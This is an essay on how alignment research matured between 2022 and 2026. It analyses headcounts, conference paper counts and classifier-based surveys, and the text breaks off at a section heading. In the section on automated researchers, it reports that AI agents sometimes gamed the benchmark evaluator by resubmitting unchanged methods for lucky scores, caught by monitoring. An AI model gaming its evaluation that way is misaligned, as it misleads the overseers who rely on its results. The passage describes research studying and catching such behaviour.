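# How alignment research changed as a discipline between 2022 and 2026

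## Alignment research in 2022 and how change in a field is judged

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, especially systems more capable than today's. It is part of technical AI safety, the wider technical effort to prevent serious unintended harm from AI. In 2022 a few hundred people worldwide worked on alignment, often in groups of fewer than ten, and they disagreed about what the central problem was. Assessing whether the field has since become a settled discipline involves counting researchers, papers and courses, and judging whether researchers now share problems and methods. Both the counts and the judgment depend on the starting point and on which work one includes.

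### The field in 2022

Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding it for behaving well rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and a system can earn the same reward for more than one reason. David Krueger's laboratory at the University of Cambridge worked on a small example, in which researchers trained an agent to reach cheese that always sat in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the top right corner. Alignment researchers usually split the problem into outer alignment, which means choosing a training goal that would be safe to pursue, and inner alignment, which means getting the system to adopt that goal instead of another one that earned the same reward. The mistake is obvious and harmless in a maze, but researchers worried about systems clever enough to hide such a mistake from the people overseeing them.

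*(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (Thomas and Eli, 2022) describes the maze experiment in an overview of 24 groups, laboratories and one-person projects. At least nine of them had started work or announced themselves since the beginning of 2021, so much of the field visible in 2022 was new.

The largest teams worked at frontier companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Thomas and Eli estimated that OpenAI had 30 alignment researchers, compared with 100 people working on making models more capable, and that DeepMind had the equivalent of 20 to 25 full-time alignment researchers. OpenAI's researchers relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the answers that people rate highly. This works poorly when people cannot judge what a model does. OpenAI proposed having AI systems help people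 judge other AI systems, and eventually using AI for alignment research. In the meantime, its researchers had models summarise books and criticise their own output. Anthropic trained a language model to be helpful, honest and harmless. It also employed Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, which is research that explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. DeepMind's team followed no single plan.

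The Alignment Research Center (ARC), with three researchers, worked on a problem it called eliciting latent knowledge. The problem starts with an AI system that predicts the world and acts on its predictions, and asks whether one can train a second system, a reporter, to tell people the information behind the first system's predictions. The obvious method is to train the reporter on questions that humans have already answered, but a reporter can score just as well by giving answers that humans would believe. Beth Barnes, also at ARC, was building tests of whether a language model could successfully seek power. This was an early case of evaluation, the testing of a model for dangerous capabilities or unwanted tendencies. Redwood Research trained a language model to continue stories without anyone in them getting hurt, as practice for making a system extremely reliable about anything.

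Other researchers did little work with existing models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had 11 research staff, who mostly wanted a mathematical account of goals and agency first, because they expected anything less exact to fail in a very capable system. John Wentworth asked what kinds of agents tend to emerge from evolution, markets and training processes. The first step of his plan was to sort out "our fundamental confusions about agency". Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley studied a game in which only the human knows what the human wants, so the machine, unsure of the goal, has a reason to defer to the human. The Center for AI Safety put much of its effort into benchmarks and competitions, hoping to attract ordinary machine-learning researchers.

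These groups could not simply compare results, because success for one was often irrelevant to another. Thomas thought there was about a 95% chance that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, would be enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches people at most intellectual work). He therefore thought that Russell's game skipped the hard part, which was getting a deep-learning system to try to do what the human wants in the first place. In his opinion, Anthropic's helpful and harmless model did not address the core problems, and OpenAI's plan dealt almost entirely with outer alignment. He gave one branch of MIRI's mathematics less than a 10% chance of connecting with deep learning in time, but called it by far the most promising direction if a solution needs formal theory. Eli was sometimes more favourable, partly because his median forecast put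 AGI 25 to 30 years away, while Thomas's put it about ten years away.

None of the people whose work the overview described had endorsed it, and the two men who wrote it admitted they knew little about academic alignment research. Their list therefore probably understates how much of this research universities were doing.

### What "pre-paradigmatic" means

People in alignment research called the field pre-paradigmatic, meaning that its researchers did not yet share basic problems, methods and standards of success. The term goes back to the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) used "paradigm" for a past achievement impressive enough to draw researchers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do.

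Optics before Newton had no such achievement. Some writers thought that light was particles coming off bodies, others that it involved something coming out of the eye. Each writer rebuilt the subject from its foundations and argued with other schools as much as he dealt with nature. Kuhn insisted that these writers were scientists who made real contributions, but he thought the net result was something less than science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that researchers in such a period spend so much energy on fundamentals that even progress within a single school is difficult.

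Insiders recognised this description of their field. Gavin and others compiled the 2023 edition of what became an annual review of active research agendas, listing the people and outputs for each. A research agenda is a line of work with a common aim or method, which often spans several papers and organisations. Gavin recalled that when he joined the field, people warned him it was pre-paradigmatic, and he said the active agendas had changed completely in the five years since. The essay *Disagreements about Alignment* treats it as uncontroversial that researchers had not resolved their core disputes over foundations, and its author doubted they would without deliberate effort.

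Kuhn's scheme, however, fits alignment imperfectly. He based it on the history of the natural sciences, where specialist journals, societies and a place in the curriculum usually arrived with a group's first paradigm. He exempted medicine, technology and law because they exist mainly to meet a need outside the profession. Alignment looks more like these fields. Its researchers want to make machines safe, and a worried government or company can pay for posts and courses even if researchers disagree about method. Kuhn also noted that the outward signs of a specialty had recently gained prestige in their own right. A field could therefore have conferences, training programmes and job titles and still be as divided as optics was before Newton.

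### Signs of maturity, and when they count as movement

It helps, then, to keep two sorts of evidence apart. A maturity indicator is an observable sign that a field is becoming a settled discipline. Social indicators concern people and institutions, and four of them have left enough data to follow from 2022 to 2026:

- the number of researchers
- the number of papers
- the researchers' employers, which include universities, companies, non-profits and safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced AI models or research their safety)
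- courses and training programmes

Intellectual indicators concern the content of research. They include the stability of research agendas from year to year and agreement about which problems matter and what would count as a solution. The state of two subfields, interpretability and evaluation, provides evidence of both. Although every paper has content, the number of papers measures activity and does not show whether they build on one another.

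Any of these can appear to change for dull reasons, and three tests help to weed those out.

To count as a change in the field, a difference between years must be larger than a new definition or a more thorough search would produce by itself. RLHF, for example, began as an alignment technique and later became a normal step in building chatbots. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of the field's research directions, gives a rough count of RLHF preprints that rises from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, and attributes the rise to the technique no longer being a safety topic. Someone who keeps counting RLHF as safety research will find very rapid growth, while someone who drops it once it becomes routine will find much less, and neither is wrong. More thorough searching can also inflate a count. Thomas and Eli spent about 75 hours on their overview and asked readers to suggest additions, so a longer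 list in a later year might only be more complete. The safest comparison is between counts that the same people made in the same way. If there are none, one can check whether the change over time is larger than the gap between rival counts of the same year.

The change must also outpace the growth of AI research as a whole. Three large machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 4,998 papers in 2022 and 12,249 in 2025, about 2.45 times as many, according to *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026). A topic that grew from 100 papers to 245 over the same years would only have kept its share. Similar reasoning applies where there is no obvious total to compare against. If machine-learning researchers of every kind were leaving universities for companies, the same move by safety researchers would be weak evidence of a change specific to safety.

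Finally, the change must last more than one year. Some entries in the 2022 overview were small and temporary, such as one person's summer project on overseeing a model through its written reasoning. A large grant or a fashionable result can raise one year's figure but have little lasting effect. The drawback of this rule is that anything that first appeared in 2026 can't be counted yet, however striking.

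### Five marks of a consolidated subfield

These tests suit totals better than subfields. Consolidation is the process by which scattered work becomes a subfield with shared questions, tools, results and ways of settling disputes, and judging it requires some picture of the end state. Kuhn's account of electricity in the eighteenth century provides one. In the first half of that century there were almost as many theories of electricity as important experimenters. Some who thought electricity was a fluid tried to bottle it, which led them to the Leyden jar, a device that stores charge. Benjamin Franklin's successful explanation of the jar was the most persuasive argument for his theory. The research that followed clearly had the marks of a consolidated subfield, except for paid posts, which came later in most sciences.

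1. A shared question. Electricians could now tell which experiments were worth doing and which would be a distraction.
2. Shared tools. They designed special equipment for selected phenomena and used it far more systematically than their predecessors had.
3. Cumulative results. Researchers start from earlier findings and add to a growing stock of solved problems, where previously each had argued from first principles.
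4. Dedicated posts or organisations. Somebody can make a career of this work in particular.
5. An accepted way to settle disputes. From 1759 electricians disagreed about whether electricity was one fluid or two. They soon concluded that no experiment could tell the two versions apart, treated them as equivalent, and carried on.

None of this requires unanimity or a finished theory. Franklin's theory of electricity never fully explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Dedicated posts are probably the easiest of the five to obtain, because money can buy them, and an accepted way to settle disputes seems the hardest. In a mature science, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the model solution that founded the tradition is also the standard for judging new solutions. Without such a standard, two groups can use the same tools on the same question for years and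 never find out which is right.

### Where the field ends

Any count of alignment research depends on how the field is defined, and nobody has the authority to set that definition. Three of the definitions in use differ greatly.

Gavin's scope is the narrowest. He wanted to cover only technical alignment, but people pointed out that this would exclude most of the work, including evaluations and less ambitious interpretability, which he classed as safety rather than alignment. So he widened the scope to technical AGI safety and included any agenda he had heard of that at least one person had recently worked on. He left out governance and secret work, and he did not search for research by ordinary laboratories and academics who do not present it as alignment. Arb Research, which produced the 2025 review, conceded that the review mostly captured problems already clear enough to write a paper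 about.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* classifies papers by their titles and abstracts, not by what researchers call themselves. A language model sorted every paper that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 onwards into one of four classes: frontier safety and misalignment; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. Only the first counts as AI safety. According to the study, the border between safety and its neighbours is inherently fuzzy, and a large part of safety research appears in preprints, workshop papers, reports and blog posts, all of which the study leaves out.

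The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks trends in AI research, uses a far broader definition. It covers research focused on making AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world use. This includes alignment with human intentions, robustness, explainability, bias and much research on how people interact with AI. ETO used analysts' labels on sample articles to build a classifier for English-language AI articles in a large academic corpus. The articles it identified from 2019 to 2024 include 11,829 with at least one author at an American organisation, according to ETO's *AI safety* page. The definition is deliberately broad, and ETO asks readers to treat its figures as estimates.

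Four imaginary pieces of work would probably fare as follows.

| Piece of work | Gavin | *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | ETO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post on the mathematics of agency | In | Out | Out |
| Conference paper on a language model's internal computations, by academics who never mention alignment | Easily missed | In | In |
| Conference paper on removing bias from credit scoring | Out | Out | In |
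| Conference paper on regulating the most capable models | Out | In | Doubtful |

The broad definition excludes some work that the narrow one includes. ETO ordinarily excludes research agendas, and an article is less likely to qualify if its main contribution is to reframe a problem or pose questions for later work. Much of MIRI's and Wentworth's work in 2022 was of that kind. The three definitions overlap, but none contains the others, so nobody can convert one count into another by adding or removing a category. Comparing a 2022 count under one definition with a 2025 count under another therefore shows very little about growth.

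## Counting the researchers

Stephen McAleese counted the people working on AI safety in 2022 and 2025, so his figures are the nearest thing to a headcount of the field over time. He counts full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each work half-time on safety count as one. For 2022 he estimated about 300 FTEs in technical AI safety and 100 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the figures at about 600 and 500. At face value, technical staff doubled in three years and non-technical staff grew fivefold. The doubling is plausible, although the data are also consistent with much slower or faster growth. Most of the fivefold rise probably comes from the 2025 count using a broader list.

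### Building the estimate

McAleese starts with a list of organisations, which he compiled in 2025 by searching with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds, and then visiting the organisations' websites. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, shared further data. The technical list has about 70 entries, including companies, non-profits, university groups and a couple of people who work alone. It covers technical AI safety as a whole, including jailbreaks, AI security and interpretability as well as alignment.

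Next he guesses how many FTEs each organisation has, using its team page, LinkedIn and publications. For companies such as Google DeepMind, he infers the number from their research agendas and outputs, and includes only teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability. He describes the final number for each organisation as an intuitive guess. The guesses add up to 629 technical FTEs, including 604 at organisations still active in 2025.

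The last step is to plot a total for every year since 2010 and fit a curve. An exponential curve fits the technical data best, with staff growing by 21% a year and the number of organisations by 24%.

As a shortcut, McAleese's curve uses each organisation's 2025 staff figure for every year since it opened. DeepMind therefore appears with 30 safety FTEs in 2010, the year it was founded. The graph showed about 50 people worldwide doing this research in 2015. A commenter who remembered that year would have guessed at most 30, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high.

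### Why the growth rates differ

Growth from 300 to 600 in three years is 26% a year. The fitted curve gives 21%, but it describes the whole period since 2010. A third estimate uses the 2025 list alone. The organisations on it that already existed in 2022, including three that closed in 2024, add up to 386 FTEs, and growth from 386 to 604 is 16% a year.

This last rate is so low because of the shortcut. If Anthropic has 40 safety FTEs in 2025, it is also counted as having 40 in 2022, so hiring by existing organisations between those years doesn't count as growth. The whole increase is the 243 FTEs at 30 organisations that opened in 2023 or later, minus the 25 FTEs at the three that closed.

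In his 2022 analysis, McAleese had instead assumed that each organisation started with one FTE and hired steadily until it reached its current size. Applied to the 2025 list, this rule gives about 160 technical FTEs for 2022 and growth of about 55% a year. That is probably too fast, because the rule implies that OpenAI had about ten safety FTEs in 2022, when Thomas and Eli's overview of the field put the number of alignment researchers there at 30. But the list alone can't establish how fast the field grew, since the same organisations and 2025 staff counts give annual growth of 16% or 55% depending on what one assumes about hiring.

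| Basis of the calculation | Technical FTEs, 2022 to 2025 | Growth a year | Non-technical FTEs, 2022 to 2025 | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's headline figures | 300 to 600 | 26% | 100 to 500 | 71% |
| McAleese's fitted model, 2010–2025 | – | 21% | – | about 30% |
| 2025 list, constant staff | 386 to 604 | 16% | 294 to 489 | 18% |
| 2025 list, steady hiring | about 160 to 604 | about 55% | about 160 to 489 | about 45% |

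The headline rate of 26% avoids both assumptions, because McAleese estimated the 2022 staff in 2022. However, the two totals cover different groups. The 2022 total included about 80 people outside the listed organisations, such as independent researchers and academics. He found most of them by going through six months of authors on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research. The 2025 total has no such group, and leaving those 80 people out of the 2022 total would raise the growth rate to about 40%. But the 2022 list had only 20 technical organisations, while 39 entries on the 2025 list already existed in 2022. Adding the missing ones to the 2022 total would lower the rate again.

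The non-technical figures changed even more for this reason. One example is the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute that studies AI ethics and the humanities as well as risk. In 2022, McAleese cut his estimate for the centre to about four people after a commenter objected to a higher figure. In 2025 he estimated 25, but someone who works there replied that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant, which would make about six. The organisations on the 2025 list that existed in 2022 have 294 FTEs between them, almost three times his original total for 2022, so very little of the 71% growth rate is supported.

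McAleese's 30% growth rate for non-technical work is also odd, because he fitted a straight line. A straight line adds the same number of people every year, so its percentage growth falls as the total rises, and 30% can only be some kind of average. As further evidence, he notes that the number of researchers with an "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to over 300 in 2025. Researchers choose these tags themselves, and some may have relabelled work they were already doing.

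### How far off the total may be

Critics most often complained that the 2025 count was too low. A researcher from the Center for Human-Compatible AI pointed out that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations. This missed many academics who work on safety without using the label or belonging to such an organisation, as well as several Chinese groups that do use the label. The researcher also put his own centre's technical staff at about 18 FTEs, compared with 10 on the list. McAleese accepted the general point and said his count would exclude a researcher who splits the week between ordinary work on language models and new alignment methods.

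The list may undercount company staff by even more. It gives OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic a total of 85 technical safety FTEs, which surprised some readers. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, published a rough estimate of safety staff at AI companies in March 2026. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of her column, she estimated about 373 people at those three companies and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Only two or three of them were at xAI. Replacing the 85 with her number would raise the technical total from 604 to about 890. That is too high if her definition of safety work is broader than McAleese's, and Mentat complains that she doesn't define the term. Even so, a gap this large is hard to explain by a few months of hiring.

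Another commenter tried to estimate the undercount from McAleese's revisions. The 2022 analysis showed fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, while the 2025 analysis showed more than 100 for the same year. The commenter reasoned that McAleese is probably missing many current researchers too, and that the true total could be 50 to 100% higher than his count. That would mean roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs.

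The revisions to past years are weak evidence that the count is too low, although there are good reasons to think it is. McAleese gave two reasons for the revisions, a longer list and a switch to assuming constant staff, and only the first involves people he had missed. The switch can account for the whole change. Under the old steady-hiring rule, the 2025 list gives about 34 FTEs for 2016, which is still below 50.

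Other errors inflated the count. Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, originally appeared twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. After a reader noticed, McAleese merged the rows into one with 30, and the active total fell from 620 to 604. The count may also be too high because not everyone at a safety organisation does safety research.

One can also test the method by its forecast. In McAleese's 2022 model, technical staff grew by 28% a year and reached 484 FTEs in 2025, about 20% below the 604 he eventually counted. That is quite good for a forecast of this kind, but it does not show how fast the field grew. Growth of 28% a year implies that the model had about 230 FTEs in 2022. If the constant-staff figure of 386 is right, that starting estimate was too low and the growth rate too high, and the errors partly cancelled out. If the steady-hiring figure of 160 is right,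 the starting estimate was too high and the growth rate too low.

Counts for the same year also disagree. Other estimates of full-time technical staff in 2022 were mostly between 100 and 200 people, while McAleese's 300 was the highest of the direct counts he compared. This threefold difference is larger than the twofold growth he found over the next three years.

The safest evidence of growth is therefore the list of new organisations. Organisations that had not existed at the end of 2022, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had about 240 FTEs in 2025. Some of these people must have come from older groups, and the numbers are still guesses, but only a large and unnoticed decline elsewhere would cancel them out. But agent foundations, the mathematical study of goals and agency, shrank from 17 FTEs among the listed organisations that existed in 2022 to 8 in 2025, mainly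 because MIRI moved from the technical list to the non-technical one in 2024 as an advocacy group.

Nobody seems to have published a headcount of the whole field in 2026. Olson's covers four companies, so the series stops in 2025.

### Comparison with capabilities research

The number of safety researchers could double while their share of AI research fell. One commenter on McAleese's post thought this was happening, and suggested that capabilities research, the work of making AI systems more powerful, was growing by 30 to 40% a year. The commenter cited a passage from *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article first published in March 2025 by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

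According to that passage, OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, Anthropic and DeepMind more than tripled, and the number of machine-learning papers had roughly doubled every two years. Over four years, OpenAI's growth averages about 78% a year, and tripling averages about 32%. Doubling every two years is 41% a year. The commenter's range includes the rate for papers and the minimum rate for Anthropic and DeepMind, but not the rate for OpenAI.

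None of these figures is a count of capabilities researchers. The staff numbers cover entire companies, including salespeople. The claim about papers comes from a September 2022 preprint, so it describes the years before McAleese's two counts, and the total presumably includes safety papers. 80,000 Hours admits that it is hard to define the workforce that is truly advancing capabilities. More careful definitions produce much larger groups. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts jobs that contribute directly to the technical development of AI systems, and found about 1.6 million American postings for such jobs since 2010. Many of these jobs involve deploying AI in ordinary businesses rather than doing the research that worries safety researchers.

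Even so, 30 to 40% a year may be about right for AI research in general. Accepted papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS rose by about 35% a year from 2022 to 2025, the period between McAleese's counts. The number of researchers may have grown more slowly, if researchers became more productive. But if it grew at anything like this rate, technical safety, growing at 26% a year, fell behind, and at 16% it fell far behind. Safety kept up only if existing organisations hired much faster than the constant-staff rule allows. As an indicator of maturity, the headcount shows that the field grew, but not that it grew faster than AI research as a whole.

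### When AI agents do some of the research

McAleese chose FTEs in 2022 because he wanted to estimate research capacity. This works as long as an hour of one researcher's time is worth roughly as much as another's on average. It works less well once some researchers can hand experiments to AI agents, which are models that carry out long series of steps by themselves.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, published in April 2026, had agents look for ways to use weak models to supervise the training of stronger ones. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gave similar agents a more practical job. It covered ten kinds of misbehaviour in models, including deception, sycophancy (caving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried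 to train the behaviour out of a small open model.

An agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up as a short paper. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour on a single chip and sent it to a separate evaluator. The agent then posted the result to a forum that the other four agents could read, and repeated the process for up to 48 hours. Each method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. The evaluator combined scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve one of them scored zero overall. It also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

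The agents improved their scores on all ten failures, and each top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with an average of two and a half years in technical AI safety and gave them up to eight hours each to design a method. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get there. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Excluding the chips for training, five agents working the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than one researcher's pay for a day.

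The study doesn't support converting the agents into an equivalent number of researchers and adding them to the headcount. The human researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, whereas the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues decline to treat this as a direct comparison for the same reason. To learn how many researchers a team of agents replaces, a study would have to let people run experiments and revise their methods too.

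Counting the agents' hours instead would be easy but not very informative. Five agents working 48 hours each make 240 hours, or six ordinary working weeks. A laboratory could multiply that number overnight by spending more money, and cut it to zero the next day. In McAleese's count, one FTE is a person who took time to train and will probably still be in the field next year. Leaving the agents out at least keeps the series comparable with 2022. But then a researcher with a thousand agents counts the same as one with none, and a flat headcount could hide a large increase in experiments.

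How much this matters depends on which parts of the work agents can do. In this study, people built the benchmarks and the agents searched for methods that scored well on them. The 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as the 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. In a separate test, agents running on the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 for about 60 hours and brought its score on a behavioural audit to 65%. The released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. However, the agents had optimised for that kind of audit, and it covered only the ten chosen failures.

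All of this work was scored on benchmarks, but no benchmark exists for much of what alignment researchers do, such as working out whether a model that behaves well in tests would also behave well when nobody can check it. The blog version of the study was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later version drops "reliably" and restricts the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which is more accurate. Even with a benchmark, the agents sometimes cheated. Monitoring caught 39 cases in 1,601 attempts, most of them agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because the agents' written reasoning tended to reveal it, but warns that this may not hold for future models.

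In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues argue that even if agents don't deliberately sabotage research, their work could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Important parts of alignment research are fuzzy and hard to supervise, so automated work could look convincing and lead a company to trust a model that isn't safe. If they are right, more agent output could leave the field worse off, and it would make no sense to convert that output into full-time-equivalent researchers for those parts of the research.

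## Counting the papers

The number of safety papers grew much faster than the number of safety researchers. Three large machine-learning conferences accepted 48 papers on AI safety in 2022 and 744 in 2025, while McAleese's estimate of technical staff doubled. Most of the papers came from people with no visible connection to a safety organisation, the group his headcount was most likely to miss. Some of the growth is probably existing kinds of research relabelled as safety, but the available counts can only put limits on how much.

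### The conference study

The conference figures come from *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, published in July 2026. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted by ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and by NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted the papers by title and abstract, and only those on frontier safety and misalignment count as AI safety.

The model placed 2,328 papers (4.2%) in the safety class. It assigned each paper to one of 17 subdomains and rated how central safety was to it on a seven-point scale. The researchers revised the model's instructions until the results fitted their criteria. They also published the model's reasoning for every safety paper, so readers can check those classifications.

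| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

From 2022 to 2025 the number of safety papers grew 15.5-fold, but the conferences were growing too. The number of safety papers equals the number of accepted papers times safety's share of them, so one can split the growth into two factors:

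744 / 48 = (12,249 / 4,998) × (6.07% / 0.96%)

15.5 ≈ 2.5 × 6.3

Conference growth alone would have raised the number of safety papers to about 118 in 2025. The actual number was 744 because safety's share of conference papers also rose 6.3-fold from 2022.

The share rose every year. It grew 1.6-fold in 2023, 2.7-fold in 2024 and 1.5-fold in 2025. The jump in 2024 may be due to research begun after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which would have reached the conferences at about that time. The 2026 total leaves out NeurIPS, so comparing 999 with 744 understates that year's growth. The share is safer to compare because it was similar at all three conferences.

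This is much better evidence of growth than the headcount. The same people applied the same definition to every year, safety outgrew the conferences as a whole, and the rise has lasted. The study's headline claim, that safety's share has risen 25-fold since 2019, is less reliable because the classifier found only nine safety papers in 2019. If it had found five more, the rise would be 16-fold.

### What the papers study

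Over all eight years, the 17 subdomains had the following totals.

| Subdomain | Papers | Subdomain | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | Scheming and deception | 34 |
| Alignment training | 457 | Agent foundations | 27 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | Policy and governance | 26 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | Control | 9 |
| Safeguards | 199 | Strategy and forecasting | 8 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | Model organisms | 5 |
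| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | Biological risk | 3 |
| Monitoring | 53 | AI welfare | 2 |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | | |

Interpretability accounts for 28% of the papers. A further third cover attacks on models and defences against those attacks: adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to fool a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures) and safeguards. Adversarial robustness was the largest subdomain from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Dangerous-capability evaluations, monitoring and work on scheming grew from almost no papers.

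Some subjects that alignment researchers care a lot about hardly appear. Control, which aims to prevent harm even from a model that is trying to cause it, has nine papers. Model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study, have five. With scheming and agent foundations, the total is 75, about 3% of all safety papers. These counts may be too low, because each paper has only one subdomain, and a paper on catching a deceptive model could easily end up under monitoring. Still, most of the growth at conferences seems to have been in subjects that ordinary machine-learning researchers can take up without accepting an argument about deceptive AI.

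The study counts every paper equally, even a narrow one on a vaguely relevant problem, because it doesn't measure how much each paper matters for the most serious risks. Its team considered scoring this, but found that language models judged it poorly and that people's judgments sometimes contradicted each other.

### Who writes them

To find out which organisations produced or supported the papers, the study compared their first pages and acknowledgements with a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked each match, separating authors' affiliations from thanks and passing mentions. It also picked a primary organisation for each paper, the one that had apparently led the work. A company counted as primary only if its authors led the paper, but a fellowship programme could count even if it appeared only in the acknowledgements.

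By this measure, MATS came first with 48 papers, followed by Mila, an academic AI institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. The study credited papers to Mila more readily than to the companies, so the order of the three means little. Counting every paper with at least one author from the organisation puts the companies ahead, with 107 papers for Google DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic. Company researchers evidently co-write many papers that other people lead. Among philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy was thanked most often, in 120 papers, followed by the Long-Term Future Fund with ten.

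However, most safety papers had no link to anyone on the list. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were linked to a tracked organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 (16%) were, out of the 954 whose full text the study could retrieve. The dedicated organisations published 30 times as many papers in 2026 as in 2019, but accounted for only about 15% of the increase in safety papers.

The study calls this a slight decline in their share. The share fell from 56% to 16%, but the 56% is based on only nine papers, too few to establish a starting point. It is better to compare 2026 with all the earlier years combined. About 600 of the 2,300 papers overall had a link. Without 2026, the count was roughly 450 of 1,350, or a third, so the 2026 share was about half the earlier average.

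The study estimates that it missed about 10% of affiliations, and correcting for this would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17%. Gaps in the list could matter more, because a university group that works entirely on safety counts as an outsider if the list omits it.

This helps explain how the number of papers could grow by about 150% a year from 2022 to 2025 while McAleese's technical headcount grew by 26%. His count starts from safety organisations, and most of the new papers came from elsewhere. Many of the people who wrote them probably work on safety for one project and on something else for the next, so they add little to the number of people who have made a career of safety research.

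### Why a much broader count gives a smaller share

ETO gives safety a smaller share of AI research than the conference study does, even though ETO's definition is far broader and covers fairness, explainability and much else. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 safety articles appeared between 2018 and 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. The conference study found 215 safety papers from 2019 to 2023 and puts the share at 8.3%.

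Part of the answer is timing, because ETO's 2% covers six years that ended just before safety's share at the three conferences jumped. From 2019 to 2023 that share was only 0.9%, so over nearly the same period the broad definition does give about twice the share of the narrow one.

The two studies also calculate safety's share from very different totals. ETO counts AI articles of every kind, and its *The state of global AI research* found about 1.2 million for 2017 to 2022. Many of these apply AI to some other field. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts medical applications alone at roughly 10% of English-language AI research. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS mostly publish research on machine learning itself, where safety is a more natural subject. A safety share of 8% at these conferences in 2026 is therefore consistent with a share of about 2% in the much larger AI literature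 up to 2023.

ETO also found slower growth. Its *The state of global AI safety research* reports that safety articles increased by 315% between 2017 and 2022, a little over fourfold. All AI research more than doubled over the same years, so safety's share at most doubled. Much of the work ETO counts, such as research on bias and explainability, was already well established.

ETO's newer data, which run to 2024, suggest that the surge at the conferences did not extend to this wider literature. The number of articles with at least one American author grew by only 66% from 2019 to 2024, or about 11% a year, while China's output grew by 365% and India's by 1,481%. American researchers write a large part of the papers at the big conferences, so American output would almost certainly have risen more if the wider literature had grown as fast as frontier safety did there.

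It would be tempting to line up ETO's three editions as a time series, but the American figures show why this fails.

| Years covered | Safety articles | With an American author | American articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | about 12,000 |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | about 13,500 |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 11,829 |

(The last world total and the first two American totals are calculated from the percentages.) The third edition dropped 2018 from the period covered by the second and added 2024. American output was growing, so the American total should have risen, but it fell by more than a tenth.

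The data had changed in the meantime. *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* explains that ETO removed a commercial database, losing roughly 7% of publications, and corrected many authors' affiliations. The removal affected regions and fields fairly evenly, so the corrections, which ETO warns lowered some counts, are the likelier cause of the fall. Growth rates within a single edition are more reliable because ETO calculates them from one version of the data.

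None of the editions covers research published only in Chinese. In its documentation, ETO attributes this to Chinese policies that make such data hard to obtain, and asks readers to be especially careful with figures for China.

### Relabelled work and classifier errors

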